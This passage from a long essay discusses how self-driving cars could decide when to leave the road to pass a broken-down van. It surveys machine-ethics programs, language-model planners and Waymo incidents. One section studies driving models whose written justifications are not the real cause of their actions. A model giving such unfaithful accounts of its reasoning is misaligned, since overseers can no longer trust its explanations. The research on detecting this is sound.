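Some driving practices are acceptable partly because drivers agree on them. Where a road narrows, it may not matter which driver goes first as long as both expect the same thing, and a car that ignored the local custom would cause confusion or a crash. For this kind of reason, one of Suryana's experts wanted cars to adapt to regional yielding habits. Driving on grass is different because it damages the turf just as much when everyone expects it.

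Krügel and Uhl make a similar argument based on people's judgements. They draw on the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's idea that imposing a risk on people can be acceptable if there is a consensus in favour of it. Software trained on the judgements of a representative sample could then help build such a consensus. They think this is better than leaving the decision to manufacturers.

But an average can hide disagreement. If half the participants put the car at step 30 and the other half at step 70, the average is 50, a position nobody chose. Helou and colleagues turned each set of votes into a single label for the more reasonable drive, so a pair of drives that split people 60 to 40 could get the same label as a pair on which everyone agreed. A single label is convenient for training, and programs trained on general moral judgements often simplify disagreement in the same way. A developer who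 kept the vote counts could at least make the car more cautious where people disagreed.

Even a large majority can be wrong about who should bear a burden. If 95% of people in a town drive past the bend and 5% live beside it, a representative survey might strongly favour using the verge, whatever the residents thought. Hansson's idea is much more convincing if the consensus must include the people at risk, but then a single resident with a small child could prevent that consensus.

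Still, without a survey, an engineer would often choose the number alone. For the private lawn, the owner's refusal should outweigh the approval of any number of strangers. But nobody has a special claim to decide how long a car should wait before using public grass, so a developer could show drivers, residents and the council the same photograph of the van and the verge and ask how many minutes the car should wait.

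## Using programs that judge everyday conduct

A survey about one photograph can answer a question about only one verge. Some researchers have built programs that use people's judgements about certain situations to produce verdicts on others. *Computational Machine Ethics*, by Zhong, Song and colleagues, describes this field as integrating moral philosophy into a machine's decisions. Much of the work concerns small daily choices, such as whether to ignore a phone call or vacuum up an insect, which are more like the grass verge question than trolley cases are.

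### A vacuum cleaner that spares ladybirds

In *Annotated Decision Trees for Simple Moral Machines*, Bendel uses the term "simple moral machine" for a system that acts morally well by following a few rules in the standard situations it was built for. To design one, he picks a single task, lists the actions the machine could take, and connects them with yes-or-no questions that can be answered from its sensor data. He then annotates each question with a moral, economic or safety reason for asking it. These annotations let other people see and dispute the assumptions behind the design, but don't affect what the machine does.

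In *LADYBIRD*, Bendel (2017) applies the method to a robot vacuum cleaner. The cleaner first checks whether something is in its path, then whether it is an animal, and also how big it is. It can ignore a cat, which is too big to fit inside it, but it stops for a ladybird. To recognise a ladybird, it looks for the right colour and then for spots. It then compares the whole shape with known species, because a piece of pizza can also be red with spots.

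Under Bendel's decision tree, a self-driving car brakes for any person less than 40 m ahead and for large or rare animals, but not for insects, because braking for them might leave it hardly able to move in summer. He notes that a formula should replace the fixed 40 m. With firm braking of 7 m/s², a car needs about 14 m to stop from 50 km/h, but about 55 m from 100 km/h.

This tree would stop the car behind the van and leave it there. A tree for getting past the van might look like this:

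| Question | If no | Comment |
|---|---|---|
| Is the grass free of people? | Wait | Moral: people there don't expect a car |
| Is it a public verge? | Wait | Moral: a lawn's owner hasn't agreed |
| Is the ground firm? | Wait | Safety: soft ground could trap the car |
| Has the car waited ten minutes? | Wait | Economic: a short delay costs less than the repair |

If every answer is yes, the car uses the verge. To answer the questions, it needs a detector for people, a map of who owns the land, some measure of the ground and a clock. The tree is easy to check, but it doesn't allow "probably" as an answer, and Bendel lists uncertain measurements among the method's drawbacks. Trees also grow quickly when questions interact. For example, an ambulance might change both how long the car should wait and how much damage it may do. Five questions that all matter on every branch need 31 nodes, more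 than the 10 to 20 Bendel considers manageable.

Bendel argues that only the owner's morality counts in a home or garden, so a moral machine there doesn't need the global ethics that critics often demand. Someone who likes ladybirds but not spiders can buy a cleaner that spares only ladybirds. This is a good answer for a living-room floor, but the council, neighbours and queuing drivers all have different interests in a roadside verge. Robophilosophy's *Wildlife Conservation at a Garden Level* describes a prototype robot mower, from the same Swiss business school, that stops when its cameras detect a hedgehog. Its designers didn't have to settle a conflict either, because hardly anyone wants to mow over hedgehogs.

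### Learning a principle from ethicists

In Bendel's method, the designer chooses the questions and their order. *GenEth* (Anderson and Anderson, 2014) presents a program that works out a principle from cases. An ethicist describes a choice between two actions, names the features that matter, and says which action is better. The program scores each action in whole numbers on how well it fulfils each duty, such as preventing harm, and subtracts the worse action's scores from the better one's.

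In their driving example, the question is when a car should take control from its driver. They used six cases:

| What the driver is doing | Better action |
|---|---|
| Moving into a clear lane to avoid an object | Leave the driver in control |
| Drifting in and out of the lane with nothing ahead | Take control |
| Speeding to take a passenger to hospital | Leave the driver in control |
| Starting to brake for a hay bale with a vehicle close behind | Take control |
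| Speeding heavily for no apparent reason | Take control |
| Failing to brake for a person ahead | Take control |

The duties are to prevent collisions, stay in the lane, respect the driver's autonomy, keep to the speed limit and prevent imminent harm to people. For the drifting driver, taking control scores (1, 1, −1, 0, 0) and leaving the driver in control scores (1, −1, 1, 0, 0), so the difference is (0, 2, −2, 0, 0). The program looks for a principle made of clauses, each of the form

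Δ₁ ≥ v₁ and Δ₂ ≥ v₂ and … and Δₙ ≥ vₙ

Here Δᵢ is the difference between two actions on duty i, and vᵢ is a lower limit. The first action counts as preferable if it satisfies at least one clause. The limits start so low that every action is preferable to every other. The program raises them until the principle produces no wrong verdicts, and adds a clause whenever a higher limit would also exclude a correct verdict.

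One of the final principle's five clauses makes an action preferable if it is better at staying in the lane, whatever else it does. Another does the same for preventing harm. If staying in the lane means hitting a person and leaving it doesn't, each action is preferable to the other, so the principle treats them as equally good. Anderson and Anderson acknowledge that six cases don't cover everything and expect further cases to refine the principle, but someone has to think of those cases first.

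Under this principle, the car would stay behind the van, because waiting keeps it in its lane and no duty concerns delay. An ethicist could add one. In an invented session, the ethicist first decides that the car should use an empty public verge to avoid an hour's wait, and then that it should stay off a private lawn in the same situation. If the only features are delay and damage to turf, the two cases have the same numbers but opposite verdicts. GenEth detects such contradictions, and the ethicist has to resolve them by adding a feature, such as the owner's consent, or a finer scale. A third verdict, against using the verge to avoid a two-minute wait, requires a finer scale for delay. The differences between using the grass and waiting might then be:

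| Case | Avoiding delay | Sparing turf | Consent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public verge, one hour | 3 | −2 | 0 | Use the grass |
| Public verge, two minutes | 2 | −2 | 0 | Wait |
| Private lawn, one hour | 3 | −2 | −2 | Wait |

A single clause (avoiding delay ≥ 3 and consent ≥ −1) picks out the first case. The method is useful here because it reveals the missing feature.

Anderson and Anderson tested GenEth by asking five ethicists 28 questions about driving, search and rescue, and medical care. The ethicists gave the same answer as the program 123 times out of 140 (88%), and on every question, most of them agreed with it. One of the five had worked on the project and agreed with the program every time. The other four agreed 95 times out of 112 (85%). About 60% of the questions were also cases the program had learned from, so the test provides little evidence of how the program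 handles new situations.

Anderson and Anderson think machines should not make decisions on which ethicists disagree. A panel of ethicists would probably agree about the lawn and the children, but it might not agree about how many minutes saved would justify leaving tyre tracks on a lawn. Ethicists also have no special expertise in that second question.

### Delphi

In *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) describe Delphi, a language model that takes a short description of conduct and outputs a judgement, such as "it's rude". They trained it on 1.7 million judgements of everyday situations from paid online workers, mostly educated white Americans, rather than from ethicists.

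On examples held back from training, Delphi's answers matched people's judgements 92.8% of the time, compared with 79.5% for GPT-4, an older general-purpose model. Delphi can also take account of context. It rates "killing a bear" as wrong, "killing a bear to save a child" as okay, and "killing a bear to please a child" as wrong. In a separate test with 259 situations, added context always moved Delphi's judgement in the same direction as people's, but agreement fell to 74.5% when the size of the change also had to match. So mentioning an ambulance would probably make Delphi's judgement of driving on the verge more favourable, but the change might be too small or too large.

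Delphi takes a sentence as input, which a car's sensors don't produce. In the van example, "Driving on grass to get past a broken-down van" leaves out the owner, the children and the length of the wait. An engineer has to decide which of these facts the software includes, and so makes much of the moral judgment before Delphi receives any input. The output is also hard to use. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, point out that an earlier version of Delphi labelled drinking soy milk with a soy allergy "bad", although this is unhealthy, not immoral. If Delphi labels driving on the grass "bad", the planner can't tell whether the problem is the law, the owner or the mud.

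Another weakness is the handling of numbers. Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality* reports that the public version of Delphi on the web rated spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children as okay, and rated it as wasteful only at $15 billion. A program that misjudges amounts of money this badly may also misjudge whether a wait of two minutes or twenty is long.

Delphi also struggles with potentially unlawful actions, according to Jiang and colleagues, who are quoted in Discover's *Ethical AI Matches Human Judgements in 90 per cent of Moral Dilemmas*. They think being in a hurry should never excuse running a red light, but an emergency might. Crossing the solid line to pass the van falls somewhere between these two cases.

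### Averages and wording

Talat and colleagues think that greater accuracy would not make a program like Delphi safe. They argue that moral questions have no answer of the kind that exists for the weight of an ox, where a crowd's average guess can be close to the truth because the ox has a weight that somebody can check. In parts of Europe, most people are prejudiced against Roma, and a model trained on their judgements could inherit those prejudices. Moral views also change through debate, as they did on slavery, while a trained model reproduces what one group thought at one time.

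Jiang and colleagues reply that Delphi predicts what people think, and that they don't present its answers as moral truths. They also see learning from many people as an advantage because it leaves less room for the researchers' own values. They accept that crowds share prejudices, and borrow a remedy from the philosopher John Rawls, who thought that ethics has to use general principles to correct judgements about particular cases, and vice versa.

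They tried this with a hybrid version. It rephrases a situation, splits it into parts, and has Delphi judge each version and part. It also applies ten general rules, such as "do not kill", and then looks for the overall judgement that leaves the fewest contradictions. In the ambulance example, it might consider "driving on the verge" and "letting an ambulance pass" separately as well as together. The hybrid was 3.7% more accurate on deliberately difficult questions and 2.0% less accurate on ordinary ones.

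Saying that Delphi only describes opinion is a fair defence of a research tool, but it would not help a company whose cars used the output to decide how to drive. The hybrid better answers the worry about majorities, because a rule can override a popular prejudice. But its authority then comes partly from whoever chose the ten rules, so nobody can also claim that it keeps the designers' values out.

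Delphi's verdicts also change with the wording. Jiang and colleagues combined 38 human rights with 213 groups of people to make 8,094 sentences, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3% of them, but only 0.2% when "have" was changed to "should have". Jiang and colleagues suggest that Delphi had learned people's ideals as well as their prejudices. The two wordings differ in meaning, since the first could be a claim about the world as it is. Still, an engineer writing the sentence about the verge could easily choose "may the car" or "should the car" without expecting the choice to matter.

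Jiang and colleagues then trained the program further on judgements about questions from the website's users, many of which concerned race and gender. This reduced the two figures to 0.7% and 0.1% but did not remove the effect.

### A language model beside the planner

Recent driving software uses general language models, often ones that also take images. *LeAD* (2025) describes a simulated case much like the van, in which a disabled vehicle blocks the lane and the ordinary planner stops the car. The software then queries a language model, which reasons about the traffic rules and the available space and outputs the command "right lane change". This one case shows that such a model can get a stuck car moving, but not how often its command would be wrong.

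The commands available to a language model matter as much as its reasoning. In *LLM-Driven Scenario-Aware Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2026), the model chooses between an aggressive and a conservative driving mode and recommends speeding up, slowing down or keeping the same speed. None of these six combinations lets it choose to use the grass verge, however well it interprets the situation.

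Language models can also interpret traffic law for the planner. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey of methods, describes a system by Cai and colleagues that retrieves the relevant laws, uses a language model to interpret them, separates binding laws from advice, and explains its decision. In Britain, its decision about driving on a pavement could depend on whether it retrieved the Highway Code or the stricter 1835 Act.

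Another safeguard is to check the model's choice mathematically. *SanDRA* (2025) calculates all the positions a car could reach within limits on its acceleration. It also checks a language model's decisions against formal versions of German traffic rules, such as keeping a safe distance, not braking abruptly without a reason and obeying the speed limit. This kind of check can stop the model from choosing a dangerous manoeuvre, but these three rules would still allow a car to drive slowly across someone's lawn.

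In *CARE-Drive*, Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues (2026) tested whether moral reasons change a model's decision. They used the situation from their group's expert interviews, in which a car follows a slow cyclist and a double solid line forbids overtaking. They gave three GPT-4.1 models a picture of the road and a list of facts such as speeds and distances, and asked whether to overtake. In some runs, the instructions also included 13 kinds of reason from expert interviews, such as safety, legality, fairness and comfort. Avoiding physical harm always came first, and the model had to weigh the other reasons.

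Each combination of model and instructions ran 30 times because the same question can produce different answers. The added reasons significantly changed the decisions and brought them closer to the experts' recommendations, but the models responded more to some changes in the situation than to others.

The experts recommended overtaking, but this is a shaky standard because many of them had only predicted what would happen. Suryana and colleagues also selected the model and instruction style that matched this recommendation most often, which partly explains the agreement in the basic scene. The runs in which they varied the traffic and the waiting time are more informative. A developer could test the van the same way by changing only the length of the wait, or only who owns the grass.

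The picture in their test showed the view ahead, so a vehicle behind the car appeared only in the list of facts. An ambulance in the queue would also have to be in that list to affect the model's recommendation. *Commit2Drive* (2026) generates such facts automatically, in short sentences like "Objects: car 12 m ahead, in lane, stationary." It includes only objects with a detection score above 0.3. If a shape on the verge that might be a child scored 0.2, the list would omit it, and the model might recommend steering onto the verge for reasons that look sensible.

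A slow answer does little harm while the car is waiting, but a car already driving on the verge at 10 km/h would travel more than 8 m if a model took three seconds to respond. So a language model might help decide whether to start the manoeuvre, but a faster part of the software has to stop the car if a child runs out.

### When the reason is not the cause

A language model can generate a sensible reason for a decision that it made in some other way. For example, a car that reports "the grass is public and empty" after driving on a verge may have driven there only because drivers in similar recordings did.

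Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, studied whether stated reasons are the real ones in Alpamayo, a family of models that write out their reasoning and then output a path. Using 200 samples, they compared versions from before and after a stage of training that rewards good driving. An annotator judged whether each piece of reasoning fitted the scene. The later version often planned a better path even when its reasoning had not improved or had become worse, so good driving is weak evidence that a model's stated reasons are the real ones.

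One way to test whether a stated reason affected a model's decision is to remove it from the scene. In one example, a fallen tree blocks the lane, the model changes lanes, and its output lists the tree as the reason. If someone edits the tree out of the picture, the car should drive straight on. For the van, a developer could add a garden fence so that the grass looks private. If the car still drove onto it, "the grass is public" did not determine the decision.

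Foutter and colleagues responded by training a second model, Pinocchio, to check whether the scene, the description, the justification, the chosen manoeuvre and the path fit together. They used its scores as rewards for the driving model. This improved their measure of faithful reasoning by 18% over training for an accurate path alone, and by 4% over an existing method that also rewards agreement between reasons and actions. On artificially altered scenes, the model also responded to rare changes 1.6 times as well as a leading alternative. But they acknowledge that consistency doesn't prove the reasoning is faithful, because a model could learn to write a coherent justification while still computing its path in another way.

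Bendel's tree and GenEth have an advantage in explaining their decisions. The clause that GenEth reports is the one that selected the action, and a developer can trace it to the ethicist's case. The explanation can still be factually wrong, for example if the map lists a private lawn as public, but the developer then knows which fact to correct.

### Should a car make moral judgements at all?

In a 2019 article, Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins examined the usual reasons for building artificial moral agents (machines with moral reasoning of their own), such as preventing harm and earning public trust. They found none of them convincing, and argued that companies should not develop such machines commercially until somebody offers better reasons.

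Talat and colleagues make a similar point with seat belts, which prevent injuries without understanding ethics. They think engineers can likewise make machines safe by following moral guidelines themselves instead of building machines that reason about morality. They also worry that a model can't be held responsible for its verdict, and that the people who supplied the training judgements never knew a car would act on them. Winfield (2025), in *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*, considers ethics for the people who build robots much more pressing than ethics for the robots themselves.

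The philosophers Paul Formosa and Malcolm Ryan replied to van Wynsberghe and Robbins that there are still strong reasons to develop artificial moral agents responsibly. One reason, suggested by Anderson and Anderson's work, is that machines can't avoid choices with an ethical side. Even staying on instead of going to sleep uses energy. The seat belt comparison is weak here because a car behind a van, unlike a seat belt with its single function, has several options, and each one, including waiting, burdens somebody.

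But this shows only that someone has to make the judgement, not that the car does. If the developers decide in advance when the car may use a verge, the car can follow their rule, acting as what Moor called an implicit ethical agent, and the developers remain responsible for the rule. The case for moral reasoning inside the car is strongest for situations the developers didn't foresee, but that is also where they have the least evidence that its reasoning is good.

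A judging program can also be useful before the car is on the road. In *Commit2Drive*, a language model reviewed driving records from a simulator for errors and contradictions. When an error came from one of the rules used to produce the records, the developers corrected the rule and regenerated all the records. This process led to two of the project's three traffic rules, one about stop signs and one about how far a red light applies. Adding them changed which actions were allowed in 3.4% of the labelled training frames. A similar review could flag that the software uses the same label for verges and lawns. The developers would still have to decide what the car may do on each, but they would have time to ask the council first.

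## Acting when no rule fits

Developers can ask the council only about situations they have thought of. The exception for public verges, modelled on rule 129, would let a self-driving car pass a stationary vehicle on empty grass. It would also let the car drive past a police car parked across the lane because of a crash round the bend. A developer could add "unless the vehicle is a police car", but then the car would wait forever behind a police car that had broken down. The next case might be a farmer's pickup holding back traffic while cattle cross, or a van that has stopped because the road ahead is under water. This is a different problem from open texture, because the police car is plainly a stationary vehicle and the exception still gives the wrong result.

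The computer scientist John McCarthy named this the qualification problem in the late 1970s. One of his examples was crossing a river in a rowing boat, which needs oars and mustn't leak. A full list of conditions would be impossibly long, because almost anything could go wrong. People plan the crossing anyway, and worry about leaks only if they notice water in the boat. McCarthy developed a similar logic, in which nothing counts as abnormal unless the known facts show that it is. A new fact can overturn an earlier conclusion, which the logic in Morignot and Nashashibi's program doesn't allow. A rule for the verge could then be short: use it if nothing about the situation is abnormal. But the car would still have to tell abnormal things, such as a police car across the lane, from normal ones, such as a dandelion.

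Goodall made a related argument about cars, based on how literally machines follow rules. He adapted a rule from Isaac Asimov's stories, that a car must never injure a person or let one come to harm. Read literally, this forbids sudden braking even to prevent a collision, because braking can give the passengers whiplash. The car might never leave the driveway, since joining traffic carries some risk. Goodall thought that adding clarifications was "somewhat futile", because cars keep encountering freak accidents, new road designs and upgrades to their own systems. He also objected that somebody would need absolute moral authority to decide what is right in every situation. That objection seems too strong, since legislators set speed limits without such authority. His point about novelty is harder to answer, because legislators can't rule on a situation that nobody has described.

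### What counting proves

Suppose a scene has 20 features that are each present or absent, such as children on the grass, an ambulance in the queue, or wet ground. These features can form 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. Someone who spent a minute on each combination, eight hours a day, would need about 2,185 working days, or nearly ten years.

Nobody is going to write a separate instruction for every combination, but a list of rules can still cover them all, because a general rule applies to many combinations at once. "Stay off the grass if there are people on it" settles half of them, or 524,288. "Stay off private land" settles half of the rest. Adding "otherwise, wait" settles everything that remains, and "always wait" would have settled every combination by itself. The hard part for developers is writing a list whose answers are all acceptable.

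Interactions between features make this harder, as they do in Bendel's decision trees, but a 21st feature that nobody thought of is a bigger difficulty. It doubles the number of combinations to 2,097,152, and the old rules don't account for it. For example, if the developers never considered police cars, the software gives the same answer whether or not one is there.

Whether acceptable behaviour can be fully specified in advance therefore depends on where the car drives. For a shuttle on a fenced track with three stops, a developer could perhaps list everything that matters. A public road is different because people keep using it in new ways. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported that as Waymo expands to 15 US cities and more, its cars keep encountering situations that they have "no script to handle". Training a network instead of writing rules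 may help, because a network can sometimes respond sensibly to a scene that resembles nothing in its training data. But it will output a path even when that path isn't sensible.

### Slowing down and stopping

When no rule fits, a car can slow down, stop somewhere safe, ask a remote operator for help, or follow directions from someone at the scene. All of these depend on the software detecting that something is wrong. It can detect that every option breaks a rule, or that an object fits no known class. It is much less likely to detect that a rule applies but leads to a bad decision.

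Slowing down is the quickest response and usually has the fewest drawbacks. Halving a car's speed cuts its braking distance to about a quarter. It also gives the sensors more time, but the software still has to use that time. In May 2026, Waymo recalled cars that might slow down but not stop for a potentially impassable flooded lane on faster roads, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which the company wrote for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. NHTSA recorded that Waymo tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps as an interim repair.

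If slowing down isn't enough, the car enters a minimal risk condition, which is the safest state, stopped or not, that it can reach when it can't continue its trip. The safest state depends on the road. On a motorway, stopping in a live lane can be more dangerous than driving slowly to the next exit. Behind the van, the car has already stopped, so it can only switch on its hazard lights and perhaps leave enough space for a tow truck.

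The place where a car first stops may be a poor place to stay. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica, California, and stopped in the traffic lane. A remote agent called 911 and later directed the car to move to the kerb, according to the NTSB. The child reported minor injuries.

Stopping is also a choice that can harm people. In May 2026, a woman posted a video showing her stuck behind two stationary Waymo cars at a traffic light. Wilson (2026), in *‘The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won’t Move’*, reports that she was there for 50 minutes and ten green lights, with a line of cars behind her, before she called 911. If ten people were stuck for the whole time, and their time was worth the $20 an hour assumed for the van, the delay cost them about $167, more than five times the estimated cost of driving across the verge. The harm could have been far worse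 if one of them had needed a hospital.

Whatever stopped those two cars, a company can limit this kind of harm by having its cars look for a stopping place that blocks fewer people and automatically alert a person after a few minutes without movement. The alert matters most in a fleet, because a situation that stops one car may well stop the next.

### Asking a person at a distance

In remote assistance, a remote operator gives the car advice or permission but does not steer it. The software sends the operator a question, typically with camera images, and the operator picks an answer. The planner treats that answer as one more fact about the scene and works out the car's movements itself. This suits problems that are easy for people but hard for software, such as telling whether a man in a yellow jacket is directing traffic or waiting for a bus.

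Asking a remote agent for help can also turn a correct decision into a wrong one. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes an incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. A school bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out, and Texas law required drivers to stop. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to do so. Three other vehicles passed the bus. The Waymo car then asked a remote agent, "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, another driver went past. The agent, who was in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus with the stop arms still out. A driver behind it followed. There was no collision, and the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

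The software seems to have given the agent's answer a lot of weight. Suppose that it had estimated a 90% chance that the bus's signals were active, and that agents answer such questions correctly 95% of the time. After a "No", the chance that the signals are active is

(0.9 · 0.05) / (0.9 · 0.05 + 0.1 · 0.95) ≈ 32%

Few people would drive past a school bus at those odds. To bring the chance below 1%, the agent would have to be wrong less than about once in 900 answers. A second "No" from another agent would lower the chance to about 2.4%, but only if the agents' mistakes were independent, which is doubtful when both are looking at the same pictures. As in the braking example, one mistake would do much more harm than the other, so the software should need much better evidence to move off than to stay.

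Waymo's software had made a different mistake with school buses a few months earlier, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Waymo had designed its cars to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, including buses. In August 2025, it changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as obstructing the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to make way. In rulebook terms, making way outranked staying stopped. This conflict could have existed for a long time without causing trouble, because the feature for making way was older than the update. In November 2025, Waymo finished installing a repair that gave priority to staying stopped.

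Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported that the regulator is reviewing whether that repair was adequate, because most of the incidents happened after it. The January case suggests that repairing the software may not be enough, because the car stopped for the bus and moved only after a person gave it a wrong answer. School Bus Fleet, a trade publication, reported that a Senate investigation has raised concerns about how companies use remote operators.

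### Approving a manoeuvre in Germany

German law makes the person at a distance part of a formal procedure. In 2021, Germany amended its Road Traffic Act to allow cars without drivers in approved areas, each under a technical supervisor. This is a person who can switch the car off and approve manoeuvres, but doesn't have to watch it all the time. If the car could continue its trip only by breaking traffic law, the procedure is as follows:

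1. The car puts itself in a minimal risk condition, which the Act defines as stopping in the safest possible place with the hazard lights on.
2. It proposes one or more manoeuvres to the supervisor and sends data about the situation.
3. The supervisor assesses the proposal, and can approve it if the data allow a judgement and the manoeuvre wouldn't endanger road safety.

The car must also check any manoeuvre the supervisor specifies. If the manoeuvre would endanger people, the car must refuse it and put itself in a minimal risk condition.

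The van is a good example because German traffic rules require vehicles to use the carriageway. The car would stop and might propose two ways past, across the solid line or along the verge. The supervisor could reject crossing the line because of the bend and approve using the verge. This avoids two weaknesses of the request in Austin. The supervisor approves a particular movement rather than confirming a fact whose consequences may not be obvious, and the car must refuse if the approved path proves dangerous.

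The procedure is less helpful with concerns other than safety. The condition for approval doesn't cover turf or delay, so a slow drive across an empty private lawn would probably meet it, although other laws protect the owner. Supervisors would also need guidance on how long to wait before approving a route over grass, because otherwise one might approve it after two minutes and another after an hour. A human supervisor can at least look up who owns the land or phone the council.

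### Following a person on the spot

Someone standing beside the van usually has better information than the car or a remote agent. The van's driver may know that the tow truck is five minutes away, and a resident may know that the grass hides a drain. Drivers sometimes also have a legal duty to follow a person's directions, such as when a police officer is directing traffic.

When someone is directing traffic, the software has to work out who is giving an instruction, what it means, and how long it lasts. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan asks what a car should do if it loses sight of the person directing traffic, if that person waves it through a red light but isn't really a police officer, or if an officer sends it towards a highway it isn't allowed to use.

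On 19 November 2026, Waymo filed a recall concerning intersections where officers direct traffic by hand. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the recall followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions, but then something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo said that an update it completed on 6 November makes its cars respond better to such directions. A human driver who loses sight of an officer behind a passing lorry normally assumes that the last instruction still applies. The car's software may have gone back to its ordinary rules instead, though Waymo's statement doesn't establish this.

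In the van example, a sensible approach is for the car to accept permission only from people entitled to give it. A police officer can direct the car across the solid line, and the owner of the lawn can let it onto the lawn if the car has some way to confirm who the owner is. The van's driver can't authorise either move, but can provide the most useful information, which is how long the van will be there.

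### Closed ramps, a market and a moving blockade

In several incidents in 2026, Waymo's cars drove where people had closed the road, apparently without recognising that they shouldn't. The first group of incidents led to a recall of 3,871 vehicles in June. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), cars in Phoenix, Arizona, drove past signs closing freeway ramps and into planned construction zones, once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane and into active construction. Waymo said that in the May incidents the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone or may have given too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

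Waymo's repair helped its cars recognize construction zones, ranked those zones above other freeway hazards, and made the cars slow down when they might be inside one. The company also got better advance information about planned closures and expanded remote assistance. Every driverless car had the new software by 29 June, but eight more incidents occurred in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* that Waymo updated the software again on 6 November to reduce the cars' exposure to such lanes, and that three cars entered coned-off lanes a few days later. Waymo then filed another recall, covering 4,488 vehicles. It reported no collisions or injuries from these events and was still working on a permanent repair in late November. Rivers (2026) explains in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On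 The Same Day* that Waymo is keeping the cars off freeways altogether in the meantime, which California had already required.

The incident in Denver was slower and less dangerous. On the morning of 20 September, a Waymo car drove into a farmers' market while vendors were setting up. TechSpot's *A driverless Waymo car wandered into a farmers market* (2026) reports that workers had moved the barricades to let vendors' vehicles in, and the car followed them. The market's manager said it wasn't driving recklessly, but people had no clear way to tell it to leave. Waymo said the car was already heading to an address on that street when the setup began, and that its system recognised the situation and drove out. The company promised to learn from the incident but didn't announce a specific fix.

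On 6 November, California Highway Patrol officers ran a "traffic break" on a freeway near San Francisco, slowing all the lanes and keeping everyone behind their patrol cars so that others could clear debris. In *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, Potter describes how a Waymo car edged towards a gap near the patrol cars and hesitated. An officer swerved into the gap, and the Waymo car went back into line. Rivers adds that the Waymo car had briefly driven onto the shoulder. The patrol said it had no contact with Waymo before or after the incident. Keeping self-driving cars off freeways prevents a repeat there, but it doesn't train the software to recognise a traffic break.

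Waymo hasn't published the rules or learned habits behind these events, so the table below is inferred from what the cars did.

| Case | What the car seems to have followed | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Closed ramps | Take the planned route if the way is clear | A closure sign overrides the route |
| Coned-off lanes | Move away from the nearest hazard | A closed lane is not an escape route from lesser hazards |
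| Farmers' market | A gap that other vehicles use is open | A gap may be open only to certain people |
| Moving blockade | Go round slow or stopped traffic if there is room | Stay behind police who are holding traffic back |
| Intersection directed by hand | Obey an officer who is in view | An instruction lasts until somebody changes it |

Each of the missing rules is easy to write down now, which supports Hogan's view that companies will solve these problems one at a time, "recall by recall". Human drivers learn much the same way. Hogan had never heard of a traffic break before moving to California, and the first one was confusing. But Hogan still slowed down and stayed behind the patrol car, inferring from general knowledge that an officer swerving across the road with flashing lights probably doesn't want to be passed. A car that learns only the particular rule will need another repair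 for the next unfamiliar situation.

The construction zones also show that one repair may not fix even a familiar problem. Waymo's June repair dealt with recognition, ranking and speed, but cars were still entering closed lanes in the autumn. The repair may still have prevented incidents, though nobody outside the company can tell how many. Taking the cars off freeways is more reliable. Like the weather limits after the flood recall, it reduces the number of situations the rules have to cover, so the company doesn't have to write a rule for each one. These restrictions make passengers' trips longer.

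The blockade is the case most relevant to the van, because going round stopped vehicles is what people would want a car to do at a breakdown. Permission to use verges would give the software one more way past the police. McCarthy's default of assuming that everything is normal until something suggests otherwise is therefore risky for a car about to leave the carriageway. A developer could reverse this default, so that the car uses the verge only if it has positive evidence of an ordinary breakdown, such as a raised bonnet, a warning triangle, or a remote agent's confirmation. The car would then sometimes wait unnecessarily behind a broken-down van, and remote agents would spend more time checking images of vans.

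## Testing the rules and deciding who approves them

Suppose a company adopts a rule that its cars may drive on a public verge at up to 10 km/h to pass a vehicle that has clearly broken down, if they have waited ten minutes and nobody is on the grass. The company's engineers can inspect the software, the map and the training data, but regulators, councils and neighbours usually can't, so they need other ways to find out whether the rule works and is acceptable.

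### Changing one fact at a time

In a scenario test, a tester sets up a scene in a simulator or on a closed track and decides beforehand what the car must do to pass. One scene proves little, since a car may stay off a lawn because its software recognises private land or because it never drives on grass. To find out which, the tester can first check that the car uses the empty public verge after ten minutes, and then change one fact at a time.

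| Variant | The car passes if it | Likely result under the company's rule |
|---|---|---|
| The grass is a private lawn | stays off, however long the van is there | Pass, if the map shows who owns the land |
| Children are playing on the verge | stays off, and stops if a child runs back onto the grass | Pass, if the sensors detect them |
| An ambulance is stuck behind the car | makes way as soon as the verge is clear | Fail, because the car waits ten minutes |
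| Nobody knows how long the van will stay | goes after ten minutes, unless the van starts to move | Pass, if the software keeps count of the time |

The rule fails in the ambulance variant because it uses the same waiting time in every situation. The company could shorten the wait when an emergency vehicle is in the queue, but it would have to rerun the other variants and also test combinations, such as an ambulance behind the car and children on the grass. Four variants have only 16 combinations, so a tester can run them all.

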